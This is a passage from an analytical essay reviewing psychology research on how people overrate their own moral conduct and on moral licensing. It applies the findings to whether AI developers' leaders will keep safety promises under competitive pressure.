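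These negotiators misjudged the direction in which pressure would change their behavior, which is a worse mistake than misjudging the size of the change. They also made concessions partly because of what they expected, so their expectation contributed to the poor result.

The negotiation experiment applies less to competition between developers than to a developer's dealings with an investor, a large customer or a government that wants a model sooner or with fewer restrictions. The developer's leaders may expect to bargain as hard as the other side, but then make concessions. The experiment doesn't imply that developers will respond to competition by slowing down. Two negotiators usually both lose if they fail to agree, so one who gives way to an aggressive opponent still gets something, whereas a developer that gives way to a rival in a race falls behind.

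### Too much weight on present intentions

Derek Koehler and Connie Poon have proposed that people predict their own behavior from how strongly they intend to do something, and adjust too little for everything else that affects whether they do it. *On the psychology of self-prediction* (Poon, Koehler and Buehler, 2014) describes a test in which Koehler and Poon asked people how likely they were to take part in a web survey for a student's research project. Some were told that their help was crucial to the project, and others only that it would be useful. Those told it was crucial had stronger intentions and gave higher predictions, but were hardly more likely to take part. A reminder just before the survey began barely changed predictions but substantially raised participation.

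About two weeks before a campus blood clinic, Koehler and Poon also asked students whether they would give blood there. Students with stronger intentions were much more confident that they would, but their actual chance of giving blood did not rise nearly as much. Overall, only 20% of the students gave blood.

On this account, leaders who believe that a promise is vital for humanity will be more confident of keeping it than leaders who think it merely sensible, but they may not be much more likely to keep it. A leader's evident conviction would then be a poor guide for outsiders too, who might reasonably take it as a sign that the company will keep its promise.

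Poon and colleagues found that drawing people's attention to obstacles and competing demands did not correct their optimism about completing their plans. The researchers asked shoppers leaving a hardware store how likely they were to finish a home or garden project within 30 days. In a telephone survey, they asked other adults about a household project or leisure activity that they hoped to complete within three months. People did not seem to be underrating the obstacles. They could acknowledge that something might get in the way and still base their prediction on how much they wanted to succeed.

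The telephone sample ranged from teenagers to people over 70, so the error isn't limited to students. But painting a room involves no moral conflict, and nobody gains by stopping the painter. These studies suggest how good intentions can produce overconfidence in general, but they don't show how much worse it becomes when someone offers a reward for giving in.

### Predicting a heated moment from a calm one

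George Loewenstein of Carnegie Mellon University has emphasised the hot–cold empathy gap, in which calm people underestimate how much fear, anger or desire will change what they do. The gap can exist even without strong emotion, whenever someone has to imagine how they would see things in different circumstances.

In *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers* (2000), Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein gave coffee mugs to 31 of 61 students and asked for the lowest price at which each would sell. The other students named the highest price they would pay. Owners wanted $5.40 on average, while buyers offered $1.56, a gap of $3.84. Each side also guessed the other's price, and both sides' guesses implied a gap of only about $2.50. Whether students had a mug affected how they imagined the other position.

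In a later study, the researchers traced part of this mistake to people's errors about themselves. People judged the other side partly by imagining what they would want in its place, and they were wrong about what they would want. This suggests that people can predict their peers' behavior only so accurately. A leader who has never been behind in a race may underestimate how much falling behind would change a rival's conduct, for the same reason that they underestimate how much it would change their own.

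Knowing about the effect did not clearly help. Nearly half of the 61 students had covered it in a psychology course, including an earlier mug experiment, and they did no better than the rest. Van Boven and his co-authors warn against giving this result much weight, because they had not checked what the students remembered. In a second experiment, a $2 reward for an accurate guess made no significant difference either.

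Direct experience of an emotion may do more to correct people's predictions. *Why are we so terrible at predicting how we'll react to things?* quotes research on the "illusion of courage", the tendency to overestimate one's willingness to do something embarrassing in public. People whom the researchers made afraid or angry became less willing to commit to a future performance. Aerobic exercise, which reduces anxiety, made people more willing. Leaf Van Boven, one of the researchers, says in a Carnegie Mellon University release (2012) that even ample experience with such situations is not enough to close the gap between what people predict and what they do.

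A developer's leaders can draw on some experience of competitive pressure when they write policies, but they tend to write them when no rival is about to launch. If the empathy gap applies to them, they should trust a forecast they make under real pressure more than one they make after the pressure has passed.

### What people should do and what they want to do

Tenbrunsel and her co-authors explain the errors differently in *Why We Aren't as Ethical as We Think We Are* (2007). They divide a person's motives between a "should" self, concerned with what is right, and a "want" self, concerned with what is appealing. The "should" self dominates when people predict how they will behave, but the "want" self dominates when they act. Afterwards the "should" self dominates again, and people remember behaving more ethically than they did.

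The last step could explain why people fail to learn from experience. If they remember a broken resolution as a kept one, or as a reasonable exception, they have no reason to lower their next forecast. A developer might do the same by describing a shortened test as an efficient one. The developer would then start the next release believing it had never cut corners, although its engineers might remember otherwise.

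One way to test this idea is to draw people's attention to what they will want in the future when they make their predictions. Program on Negotiation's *Negotiation Techniques* reports that research involving Sillito and Tenbrunsel did this. When people considered how they would feel in a coming negotiation, including their fear of ending without a deal, they predicted their own behavior more accurately. They admitted that they might not fight a competitive opponent.

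This result seems to conflict with the hardware-store study, in which thinking about obstacles did not help. The reason may be that obstacles, such as running out of paint, prevent people from doing what they want, while the negotiators had to consider that they would want something else. If so, a developer would learn more by asking what its leaders will want once a rival has released a better model than by listing events that could delay its safety tests. This explanation is tentative, because the studies also measured different kinds of conduct.

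### When people behave better than they predict

In at least one experiment, people underrated their own morality. Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011), in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, gave students in Toronto 15 tedious arithmetic problems and offered them $5 for getting at least ten right. The students believed that a software fault would show them an answer whenever they pressed the space bar, and that nobody could tell if they did. They cheated on 0.96 problems on average, whereas students who only imagined the test predicted they would cheat on 4.82.

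The comparison involved just 39 people, but a larger pilot study had found a difference of about the same size. The students' predictions varied widely, so a minority who expected to cheat on most of the problems may account for much of the average.

Sensors recorded the students' heartbeat, breathing and sweating. Those who had a real chance to cheat reacted more strongly than those who only imagined having one, and students with stronger reactions tended to cheat less. Teper and her co-authors conclude that the students who made predictions did not foresee how uncomfortable cheating would make them.

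In a follow-up, *Perceptions of Affect Shape the Gap Between Moral Behaviors and Moral Forecasts*, Teper, Tullett and colleagues again found that people cheated less than others predicted. This time they also gave some of the predictors false signals that their bodies were highly aroused, and those people's forecasts came closer to real behaviour. Because the researchers controlled the signals, this is stronger evidence than the earlier measurements that emotion matters.

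The arithmetic test and Balcetis and Dunning's self-marked quiz both gave people a chance to cheat, but people cheated less than predicted on the test and more than predicted on the quiz. A simple desire to look good cannot explain both errors. The "should" self is also hard to reconcile with the arithmetic result, since it should have led people to predict that they would be honest. The empathy gap can explain both errors, because emotion may restrain people in one situation and tempt them in another. Giving too much weight to intentions can also explain both, because someone who calmly plans to cheat may overestimate the chance of going through with it, just as someone who plans to give blood does.

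Whether a developer keeps its promise depends largely on how it feels to break it. Students who cheated in the Toronto experiment had to press a key each time, knowing that it was cheating. A company can weaken its testing by moving a deadline, and dozens of people may each approve a small part of the change. Perhaps none of them has the feeling that stopped the students. An engineer who has to sign a false test report might feel it strongly. If so, outright fraud would be rarer than a calm forecast suggests, and small, unannounced cuts to testing would be more common.

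### Smaller errors in some cultures

Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008), in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?*, compared people from cultures that stress personal independence with people from cultures that stress obligations to a group. They asked participants to predict their own behavior in sharing a reward, donating money and avoiding rudeness. The individualists overestimated how well they would behave, while the collectivists were generally more accurate. Both groups were roughly right about their peers. A fourth study found the same contrast between individualists and collectivists within one cultural group.

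In one of the studies, children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give to other children, and a week later the researchers asked them to give some. Dunning reports that children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave many fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave about as many as they had predicted.

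These results weaken the case that the holier-than-thou effect is a fixed feature of human nature. But a study of children and sweets is weak evidence that developers in China or Japan would predict their own conduct better than those in California. A company's culture could matter as much as its country's, although none of the experiments tested this. For example, staff who see their employer as the only responsible firm among reckless rivals might overrate it more than staff who see it as one of several firms under the same pressures.

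### Students, small sums and repeated studies

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo's experiment in Palermo found a gap of 65 points between what people predicted and what they did, close to the 73 points in the Dutch experiment. But the two experiments shared researchers, and most of the holier-than-thou studies come from Dunning and his collaborators. Dunning's group has found the effect in studies involving flowers, votes, games and spilled jigsaw pieces, so a fluke is unlikely to explain it, but a weakness in their general method could affect all of these studies. Replications by independent teams with larger samples would be a stronger check than more variations from the same group.

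The use of students and small stakes also limits the evidence. Participants stood to lose a few dollars, a little time or an awkward moment with a stranger, so the gaps of 23 to 73 points can't be used as estimates for a company deciding whether to delay a product. Larger stakes could make the error bigger or smaller. A developer has months to make a forecast and lawyers and directors who can question it, while the Palermo students had two minutes alone to decide. But larger stakes also make giving in much more rewarding. The mug experiment, with its $2 prize, can't show whether a serious penalty for a bad forecast would make people more careful.

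The daffodil buyers were predicting only a month ahead, whereas a safety framework may have to hold for years. In Palermo, one group of students predicted and another acted, but the researchers had assigned them at random, so the groups were alike on average. A company's future decision-makers are not a random draw from its present ones. Investors who want faster releases may help to choose them, and cautious staff may have left by then.

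A developer that publishes its promise may keep it partly because employees, journalists and regulators can hold it to account. The Palermo students who predicted that they would refuse were under no such pressure, because they never had to act on their prediction and nobody would have known if they had failed to.

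## Surveys of how people rate themselves, their profession and their employer

The students at the daffodil sale predicted a single purchase. Survey questions are vaguer, such as how honest respondents think they are compared with the average person. But the respondents have included doctors, scientists and other working people, who resemble an AI developer's staff more than students do.

### Nearly everyone claims to be more moral than average

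Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, asked 270 adults online to rate from 1 to 7 how well 30 traits described themselves and the average person. Ten traits concerned morality (such as honest or disloyal), ten competence (such as hard-working or lazy) and ten sociability (such as warm or rude). On average, participants rated themselves 6.1 for trustworthiness and the average person 4.3.

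Such a gap may be reasonable, since a cautious guess about strangers will fall nearer the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay worked out how large a gap this caution could justify. They also had participants rate how desirable each trait was. For moral traits, each extra point of desirability raised ratings of the average person by 0.21 points and self-ratings by 0.76.

The calculation works because a person's own traits are evidence about other people's. Participants described themselves very similarly on moral traits. When someone rated herself a point higher on one moral trait than on another, the group's average self-rating was typically about 0.85 points higher too. Dividing 0.21 by 0.85 gives 0.25, which is how steeply self-ratings should have risen if people had sensibly based their opinion of the average person on their opinion of themselves. Self-ratings actually rose three times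 as steeply.

| Traits | Average person | Justified self-rating | Actual self-rating | People above the justified level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 50% |
| Competence | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 81% |
| Morality | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 90% |

Without any bias, about half the participants would rate themselves above the justified level by chance, and about half did for sociability. The bias was strongest for morality because participants were most alike in how highly they rated themselves on it. That similarity should have led them to rate other people higher too, but it didn't.

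This shows that people's opinions of themselves are inconsistent with their opinions of others, but not which are wrong. The method uses the participants' self-ratings as the best guide to the average person. If they were all flattering themselves, their low opinion of the average person could be accurate. Epley and Dunning's experiments, which counted good deeds, suggest that the larger error is usually in people's beliefs about themselves.

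A bad record doesn't seem to stop people from believing they are more moral than others. Tappin and McKay cite a study in which violent criminals considered themselves more moral than law-abiding citizens. A developer that has broken a promise could therefore still sincerely believe it is the most trustworthy in the industry.

The same researchers later tested whether people who feel morally superior behave any better. In *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, participants played two games. In one, a player could send any part of 20 cents to a stranger, the researchers tripled it, and the stranger decided how much to return. In the other, a player chose how much of 30 cents to give away. Feelings of superiority did not predict trust, trustworthiness or fairness.

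People with a high opinion of their own morality gave slightly more (the correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.15), but so did people with a high opinion of others. People who feel superior tend to think well of themselves and badly of everyone else, and Tappin and McKay suggest that these two opinions have opposite effects on their behaviour. Differences in how people saw others explained most of the variation in how superior they felt.

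An AI executive who says her company is more responsible than its rivals may therefore mostly be expressing distrust of them. Her claim would then tell outsiders little about how her company will behave, and her distrust could even make her less willing to hold back. A game played for 30 cents is weak evidence about a decision worth billions, although Tappin and McKay cite reviews showing that people play these games in much the same way for larger sums.

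### Less evil, but not more saintly

Experiments by Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley narrowed down what people mean when they call themselves more moral than others. According to Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?*, participants thought they were less likely than others to steal a waiter's $20 tip, but no more likely to return a lost wallet.

In one experiment, pairs of participants had a chance to win $10. The researchers told some people to keep $9 and others to keep $1, then asked everyone whether the people given these instructions would have done the same if free to choose. Those who kept $9 were less likely than their partners to think the selfish split reflected their true character, but those who gave away $9 were no more likely than their partners to think their generosity reflected theirs.

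The daffodil sale doesn't quite fit this pattern, because students thought they were more likely than their peers to do something good. Chicago Booth's *"Holier than thou" or less evil than you?* describes the gap between how people rate themselves and others as much smaller for good actions than for bad ones, so it can still appear in some cases like the daffodil sale.

Some developers may claim only to be less reckless than their rivals. If their leaders resemble Klein and Epley's participants, they are more likely to overrate themselves when they make this claim than when they claim to be unusually virtuous, so outsiders shouldn't give it extra credit for sounding modest.

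Klein and Epley's explanation is that people judge themselves by their intentions and others by the actions they see. A developer's leaders know why they shortened a test. When a rival shortens one, they see only the shortened test and may put it down to carelessness. Two companies could therefore do the same thing and each conclude that the other was worse.

Overrating oneself could also weaken a company's precautions. Klein warns that employees may ignore a policy against misconduct because they think it doesn't apply to them. Leaders who can't imagine themselves skipping a safety test have little reason to write a rule about what happens if they do.

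### Failings that people do not notice

People also believe they are less biased than others, a tendency that Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). They described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.3 and the average American's at 6.8.

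Because Stanford students may be right to think themselves sharper than the average American, the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap persisted, though it shrank to 0.8 points. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport found the same kind of gap.

However, the students did not claim to be less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking or setting overoptimistic deadlines. Pronin and colleagues argue that people admit to failings they can observe in themselves, such as missing a deadline, and deny those they don't notice. They could not fully rule out vanity as the explanation, because the biases that people fail to notice also tend to be more embarrassing.

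Telling people about a bias did little to help them see it in themselves. In another study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student across six traits, including objectivity and selfishness. They then read that 70–80% of people overrate themselves in this way. Only 24% of the 79 accepted that they had done so, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest.

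Competitive pressure can influence a company's managers with or without their noticing. They will almost certainly notice if they release a model two months earlier than planned. But if a rival's launch makes them slightly more willing to accept a worrying test result as a false alarm, each of them may see this as ordinary technical judgement. They would then predict that competition won't affect their safety decisions, and later report that it didn't. Warning them about overconfidence probably wouldn't change their minds, since a warning like that didn't sway most of the Stanford students.

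### Doctors, drug companies and scientists

Doctors are perhaps the closest professional comparison, because they have a duty to put patients first while drug companies spend money to influence them. *Of principles and pens* (Steinman et al., 2001) surveyed 105 of the 117 first- and second-year doctors in one hospital training programme. Of those surveyed, 61% said that the industry's promotions and contacts did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought the same of other doctors.

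The two answers don't strictly contradict each other. If gifts swayed 39% of doctors, the other 61% could truthfully say they were immune, and almost everyone could truthfully say that some other doctors were not. The researchers did not check prescriptions, so they could not tell which doctors were right about themselves.

The doctors also reported which gifts they had taken. All thirteen who thought it wrong to accept lunches at conferences had accepted them, and all eighteen who thought it wrong to accept pens had accepted pens. The doctors judged whether a gift was appropriate more by its price than by its educational value, which makes sense if they thought a small gift could not affect them.

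*Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically* (2017), a review of earlier research, reports that most physicians considered themselves immune to the influence of gifts. Evidence on prescribing suggests that many doctors are wrong about this. Doctors who accepted free samples prescribed more branded drugs, and those who attended company-sponsored lectures prescribed more of the sponsor's drugs without enough evidence that they were better. Some of these doctors may already have favoured the drugs.

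In *Public perceptions of physician-pharmaceutical industry relationships and trust in physicians* (2023), 56% of 1,000 members of the public thought that restaurant meals from drug companies influenced doctors' prescribing, compared with 10% of 1,636 physicians. The public could be overestimating the effect, since it has no special knowledge of prescribing. But the doctors have a stake in the answer, as an AI developer's staff do when asked whether investors affect their safety decisions.

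More than two thirds of the trainee doctors agreed that it was appropriate for hospitals to have rules about contact with the industry, but most of them thought they did not need such rules themselves. Professionals who overrate their own resistance may therefore still accept limits that apply to everyone. If so, it could be easier to agree on limits for the whole AI industry than to persuade any one developer that it is at risk.

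In a much larger survey, reported in *Bounded research ethicality*, Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024) asked 11,050 researchers in Sweden about their profession as well as themselves. They gave the researchers a description of good research practice that included honest reporting and openness about commercial interests.

| How well they follow good practice | Better | The same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
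| Myself, compared with others in my field | 44% | 55% | under 1% |
| My field, compared with other fields | 29% | 63% | 8% |

People therefore extend some of their flattering view of themselves to their own groups, though on average the researchers favoured their field only about half as strongly as they favoured themselves. An AI company's staff may favour their employer more strongly than scientists favour their field, since many of them could have joined a rival. Staff who chose the company for its safety reputation would also have some good reason to think it better.

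Only a third of the researchers whom Lindkvist and colleagues contacted replied. Scientists who care about good practice may have been more likely to reply, so some respondents may really have been better than their peers. But that could hardly explain a ratio of more than 44 to 1.

### How most people can be right to think they are above average

The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra dispute the usual reading of surveys in which most people rate themselves above average. In *Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011), they argue that such answers alone cannot show overconfidence, because people who reason perfectly but are uncertain about themselves could give the same answers.

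An earlier paper, *Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007), gives an example about drivers. Suppose there are 15 drivers, five each of low, medium and high skill, and none of them knows which group they are in. In a year of driving, a low-skilled driver has an 80% chance of causing an accident, a medium-skilled driver has a 40% chance, and a high-skilled driver never causes one. On average the year turns out like this:

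| | Low skill | Medium skill | High skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Accident | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Nine of the drivers had no accident, and five of those nine are highly skilled. If each of the nine knows this, each can correctly conclude that she is probably in the top third. So 60% of all the drivers can believe they are probably in the top third without reasoning badly.

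AI developers could be in a similar position after a quiet year, when most have kept their promises and each can reasonably think it is more reliable than average.

But there is a limit to how sure they can all be. Each of the nine drivers has a five-ninths chance of being highly skilled, and those chances add up to five, the number of drivers who are. If people reason correctly, their estimated chances of being in the top half of a group must likewise average 50%. If 90% say they are in the top half, those people can all be reasonable only if they are, on average, no more than about 56% sure. Most surveys don't ask how sure people are, so a count of those who feel above average proves little.

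The Swedish answers come very close to this limit. If "the same" means an even chance of being in the better half of one's field, then the 44% who chose "better" could be only about 51% sure, on average, that they were in that half, because almost nobody chose "worse". It seems unlikely that so many scientists would claim to be better than their colleagues with so little confidence, so some were probably overrating themselves.

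Tappin and McKay's results also hold up fairly well against Benoît and Dubra's argument. People's best estimates of themselves should average out to the truth across a group, so the argument doesn't easily explain why participants rated themselves 6.1 for trustworthiness and the average person 4.3. But people may define trustworthiness differently. Someone who never misses an appointment and someone who never reveals a secret can each be more trustworthy than average by their own standard.

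Studies that compare predictions with conduct can avoid the objection if the gap is large enough. In Palermo, 86% of students said they would refuse the psychologist's request. Even if each of them was barely more than half sure, and the rest were certain they would obey, their predictions implied that at least 43% would refuse, but only 21% did. The daffodil sale is less conclusive. There, 83% of students said they would buy a flower, which on the same assumptions implies that about 42% would, and 43% did. Those students were probably more than barely half sure, but the figures alone don't prove it.

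Benoît and Dubra later worked with the psychologist Don Moore to design tests whose results their own objection could not explain. In two experiments with easy quizzes, people still placed themselves higher than a rational population would (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013). People are therefore overconfident about their rank in at least some settings, though many of the older surveys could not establish this. The quizzes tested knowledge, so the result doesn't show that developers overrate their integrity.

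### What AI staff have said about their own companies

Staff at AI companies have expressed their views in interviews, petitions and resignations. Unlike survey respondents, they chose to come forward, and nobody has asked them to rate their own employer and its rivals on the same scale. Their statements can still show whether insiders recognise the pressure on their own company.

Some employees of AI companies doubt their own employer's safety practices. In early 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI published a report for the US State Department, after speaking to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes one employee who thought their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down its work. Another worried that their lab could not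 contain the systems it expected to build soon. Many technical staff privately thought their company's security was too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing its models.

The report does not name these employees or their companies, and worried employees probably had more reason to contribute to it than contented ones did. Perrigo adds that many hesitated to go public because they expected to lose their influence over later decisions. Their concerns show that some staff did not think their own company was a safe exception, but they do not show how many.

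Far more people signed the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, and they did so by name. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the total had passed 1,200 the day after publication, and Willison (2026) put it at 1,324 a few days later. According to a tally quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026), 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. These percentages are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn, and they don't show what the other 96% of employees thought.

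Senior people signed too, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The text they signed attributes the pressure to "each company", which includes their own. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The students in the jigsaw experiment, by contrast, made an exception for themselves.

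However, someone can recognise the pressure on a company and still expect the company to resist it. Amodei signed the statement in July, and in November he predicted that Anthropic would stop if it had to. Recognising the pressure doesn't make his prediction more likely to be accurate.

It is also fairly comfortable to say that no company can slow down alone, because this blames the race. Pronin and colleagues found that people did not claim to be less prone than others to the biases that reflected least badly on them. It would be much harder to admit that one's own team dismissed a worrying test result because a rival was about to launch, and the petition did not require anyone to do that.

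In September 2026, two insiders at Anthropic judged the company differently. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly", as Axios reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's warning about the danger but said he believed the company was "trying its best". Coxon judged the two companies by their actions, while Hubinger gave weight to his own company's intentions, much as Klein and Epley would expect. Both could be right, since a company can try its best and still act irresponsibly. Hubinger also acknowledged Anthropic's faults, saying it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

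Earlier that year, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter about military uses of AI, after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their complaint that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". The employees argued that this could work only while the companies did not know each other's positions.

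If so, underrating one's rivals is itself dangerous. Tappin and McKay cite research by Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning on why people are too cynical about strangers. Someone who trusts a stranger and loses money learns from it, but someone who refuses to trust never finds out whether the stranger would have been honest. Developers' evidence about each other may be similarly lopsided. They hear at once when a rival rushes out a model, but may never hear that it held one back for a month to finish testing. They could then overestimate the pressure from their rivals and give way to it.

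## Moral licensing and how well its evidence has held up

Moral licensing is the idea that a good opinion of oneself can lead to bad conduct, in addition to the bad forecasts discussed so far. If it is right, a developer that has just published important safety research is more likely to cut a corner, and its promises are least reliable when its leaders have most reason to feel proud. Dozens of experiments once seemed to support this idea, but much of that evidence has not held up under closer checks.

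### Credit and credentials

*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways psychologists have proposed that a good deed could license a bad one. In one, a good deed may work like money in a bank. It raises people's view of their own morality above the level they need to feel comfortable, so they can do something they know is wrong and still feel decent. An executive might reason, for example, that the company has spent heavily on safety this year and can therefore skip one test.

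Alternatively, a good deed may work like a credential, changing how people interpret what they do next. Someone who has shown that she isn't sexist can prefer a man for a job and see this as a fair judgement of the candidates. In the same way, the executive would reason that careful people don't skip tests that matter, so this test can't have mattered.

If good deeds work as credit, they can license almost any later act, although people may avoid openly breaking the principle they have just upheld because that would look hypocritical. If they work as credentials, they should license only ambiguous acts in the same area as the good deed. A gift to charity could give an executive credit towards skipping a test, but it is not evidence that the test was unnecessary.

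A developer would also find licensing through moral credentials harder to notice than licensing through moral credit, which leaves leaders aware that they have lapsed. Credentials change leaders' idea of what counts as a lapse. This is one more reason to judge a developer by the standard its leaders held when they made the promise.

### Three experiments on hiring

Research on moral licensing began with Monin and Miller's *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001). In the first experiment, 119 Princeton students marked five insulting statements about women as right or wrong. Half read statements about "most women" that were easy to reject, such as that most women are not really smart. The others read the same statements about "some women" and rejected fewer. Another 81 students read no statements.

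All the students then imagined that they ran a small cement company and needed someone to visit building sites and bargain with foremen. They rated whether the job suited one sex better, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no difference and higher numbers favoured men. Men who had judged the statements about "most women" averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who had judged "some women" and 4.6 for men who had read nothing. Women averaged 4.3 or 4.4 in every group.

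Reading sexist remarks might have made the men more sexist, so Monin and Miller asked another 39 men only to rate how ambiguous the statements were. These men had no chance to reject the statements, and the wording did not affect their answers about the job.

In the second experiment, 132 students chose one of five applicants for a consulting job. One applicant clearly had the best record, and the researchers varied whether this was a white man, a white woman or a Black man. The students then considered either the cement job or a vacancy in a rural police force whose officers told racist jokes. Students who had been able to hire a woman or a Black man more strongly favoured a man for the cement job or a white officer for the police job, averaging 4.8 compared with 4.4 for students whose best applicant was a white man.

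Hiring the best applicant is weak evidence of fairness, since anyone who wanted a good employee would do it. A developer could similarly take moral pride in tests that it needed to run anyway to sell its model. But the students' later answers were not plainly wrong, because Monin and Miller wrote the scenarios so that someone could favour a man or a white officer for practical reasons. A shift of 0.4 points on such a question is much less serious than breaking a promise.

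The third experiment tested whether a good deed has a licensing effect only when other people know about it. Some students answered the police question for a new experimenter, who apparently knew nothing about their earlier choice. Their average was 4.8, close to the 4.9 for students who dealt with one experimenter throughout and well above the 4.2 for students who had no chance to hire a Black applicant. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly by reassuring people about themselves, but the experiment had only about ten students in each group.

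### How much remains after correction

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 comparisons involving 7,397 people, with an average effect of d = 0.31 (Cohen's d). If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person who had done something good would behave worse than a random person from the comparison group about 59% of the time.

But published studies averaged an effect of 0.43, and among them the smallest studies tended to report the largest effects. A small study can reach statistical significance only if its measured effect is large, so this pattern suggests that researchers left many nonsignificant results unpublished.

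Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for the missing results. They started from a slightly larger collection by another team and removed its errors, including an effect of about 0.5 that the team had entered twice, both times as more than 3. The remaining 76 results averaged 0.27.

Kuper and Bott then applied two corrections. The first relates the size of each effect to the imprecision of its study and extends the trend to a hypothetical study with no imprecision. This gave −0.05, effectively zero. The second estimates how much less likely researchers are to publish non-significant results and adjusts for the missing ones. This gave 0.18. A true effect between 0.06 and 0.16 would fall within both margins of error. Kuper and Bott suspect that even 0.18 is too high, because the estimate fell to about 0.05 or lower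 when they assumed that researchers also publish results that narrowly miss significance.

New experiments avoid the problem of missing results if the researchers publish whatever they find. Many laboratories jointly repeated Monin and Miller's work with 3,134 people and found an effect of 0.15, about half the average that Blanken and colleagues had reported. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the second hiring experiment online with 932 people. The effect was close to zero for ethnicity (0.02 to 0.08). For gender, it was moderately large but opposite to what moral licensing predicts (−0.38 to −0.50), so having the chance to hire a woman made people less inclined to favour a man afterwards.

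Critics could still have picked weak experiments to repeat. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) avoided this by choosing about twenty studies at random from the literature and repeating them online with two and a half times as many participants. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but in only two of the 25 findings from the repeats, one of them marginal. Five showed the opposite effect and 18 showed no clear effect.

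Ferguson and colleagues pooled 217 results from 31,242 people who had first done, remembered or imagined something good. They found moral licensing only in experiments where the later act was overtly bad, such as cheating. The average effect in those experiments was 0.25, but correcting for missing results reduced it to roughly zero.

The researchers also sorted the experiments by whether moral credit or moral credentials should have produced licensing. Neither group showed it. Where credentials should have produced licensing, people behaved slightly better after a good deed, although this effect disappeared when the researchers classified ambiguous acts differently. So even if some licensing exists, neither explanation correctly predicts where to find it.

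### Whether anyone is watching

Rotella, Jung and colleagues argue in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* that licensing is mostly about reputation. Someone who has just shown good character to other people can relax a little without losing their respect. They offer this as a reason for the failed replications, many of which took place online, where a participant alone at a computer has nobody to impress.

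To test this, they classified 115 experiments with 21,770 participants by whether anyone could see what the participants did. The table lists their results below those of the earlier analyses.

| Experiments | Average effect | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Kuper and Bott's 76 results | 0.27 | −0.05 or 0.18 |
| Overtly bad later act | 0.25 | about 0 |
| Nobody watching | 0.13 | about 0 |
| Others present but not watching | 0.27 | about 0 |
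| Somebody directly watching | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The last row is the best remaining evidence for licensing, but it comes from only 11 results with 546 participants, and its margin of error runs from 0 to 0.79. Experiments with an observer may also have differed from the others in ways that nobody recorded.

Two other findings fit poorly with the explanation. A reputation should help only with people who know about it, but the students in Monin and Miller's third experiment behaved the same way in front of a newcomer. Ferguson and colleagues also found no clear difference between experiments in which the same audience apparently saw both acts and those with separate audiences. Rotella and colleagues could still be right, because Monin and Miller's result comes from only thirty students and Ferguson's team did not compare watched with unwatched participants.

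The best estimate of licensing is therefore about zero for people who act unobserved. People under direct observation may show a moderate effect, but one large experiment could overturn that result. If a developer would otherwise keep a promise 90% of the time, an effect of 0.15 would lower this to about 87%, and an effect of 0.51 would lower it to about 78%. These figures assume that effects on strangers in a laboratory carry over unchanged to a company, which nobody has shown.

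The weak evidence also makes licensing a less convincing explanation of why some Zurich students changed their price from round to round, and ordinary indecision seems at least as likely.

### When good deeds lead to more good deeds

Much of psychology gives reason to expect the opposite of licensing. People like to be consistent, and they learn what they are like partly from what they have done. Someone who gives to charity may conclude that she is generous and give again.

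The clearest support for consistency comes from "foot-in-the-door" experiments, in which a researcher asks for a small favour and then a larger one. In one that Ferguson and colleagues describe, people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were then more likely to sign up to give blood. Across 37 such results, the average effect was 0.44 towards consistency, and correcting for missing results did not reduce it. In other kinds of experiment where the later act was a good one, the average effect was almost exactly zero.

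A developer that accepts a modest safety measure might therefore accept a demanding one more easily. But these participants were answering polite requests for help, and no rival gained when they agreed. The Palermo students who refused more often after an earlier refusal are a somewhat closer comparison.

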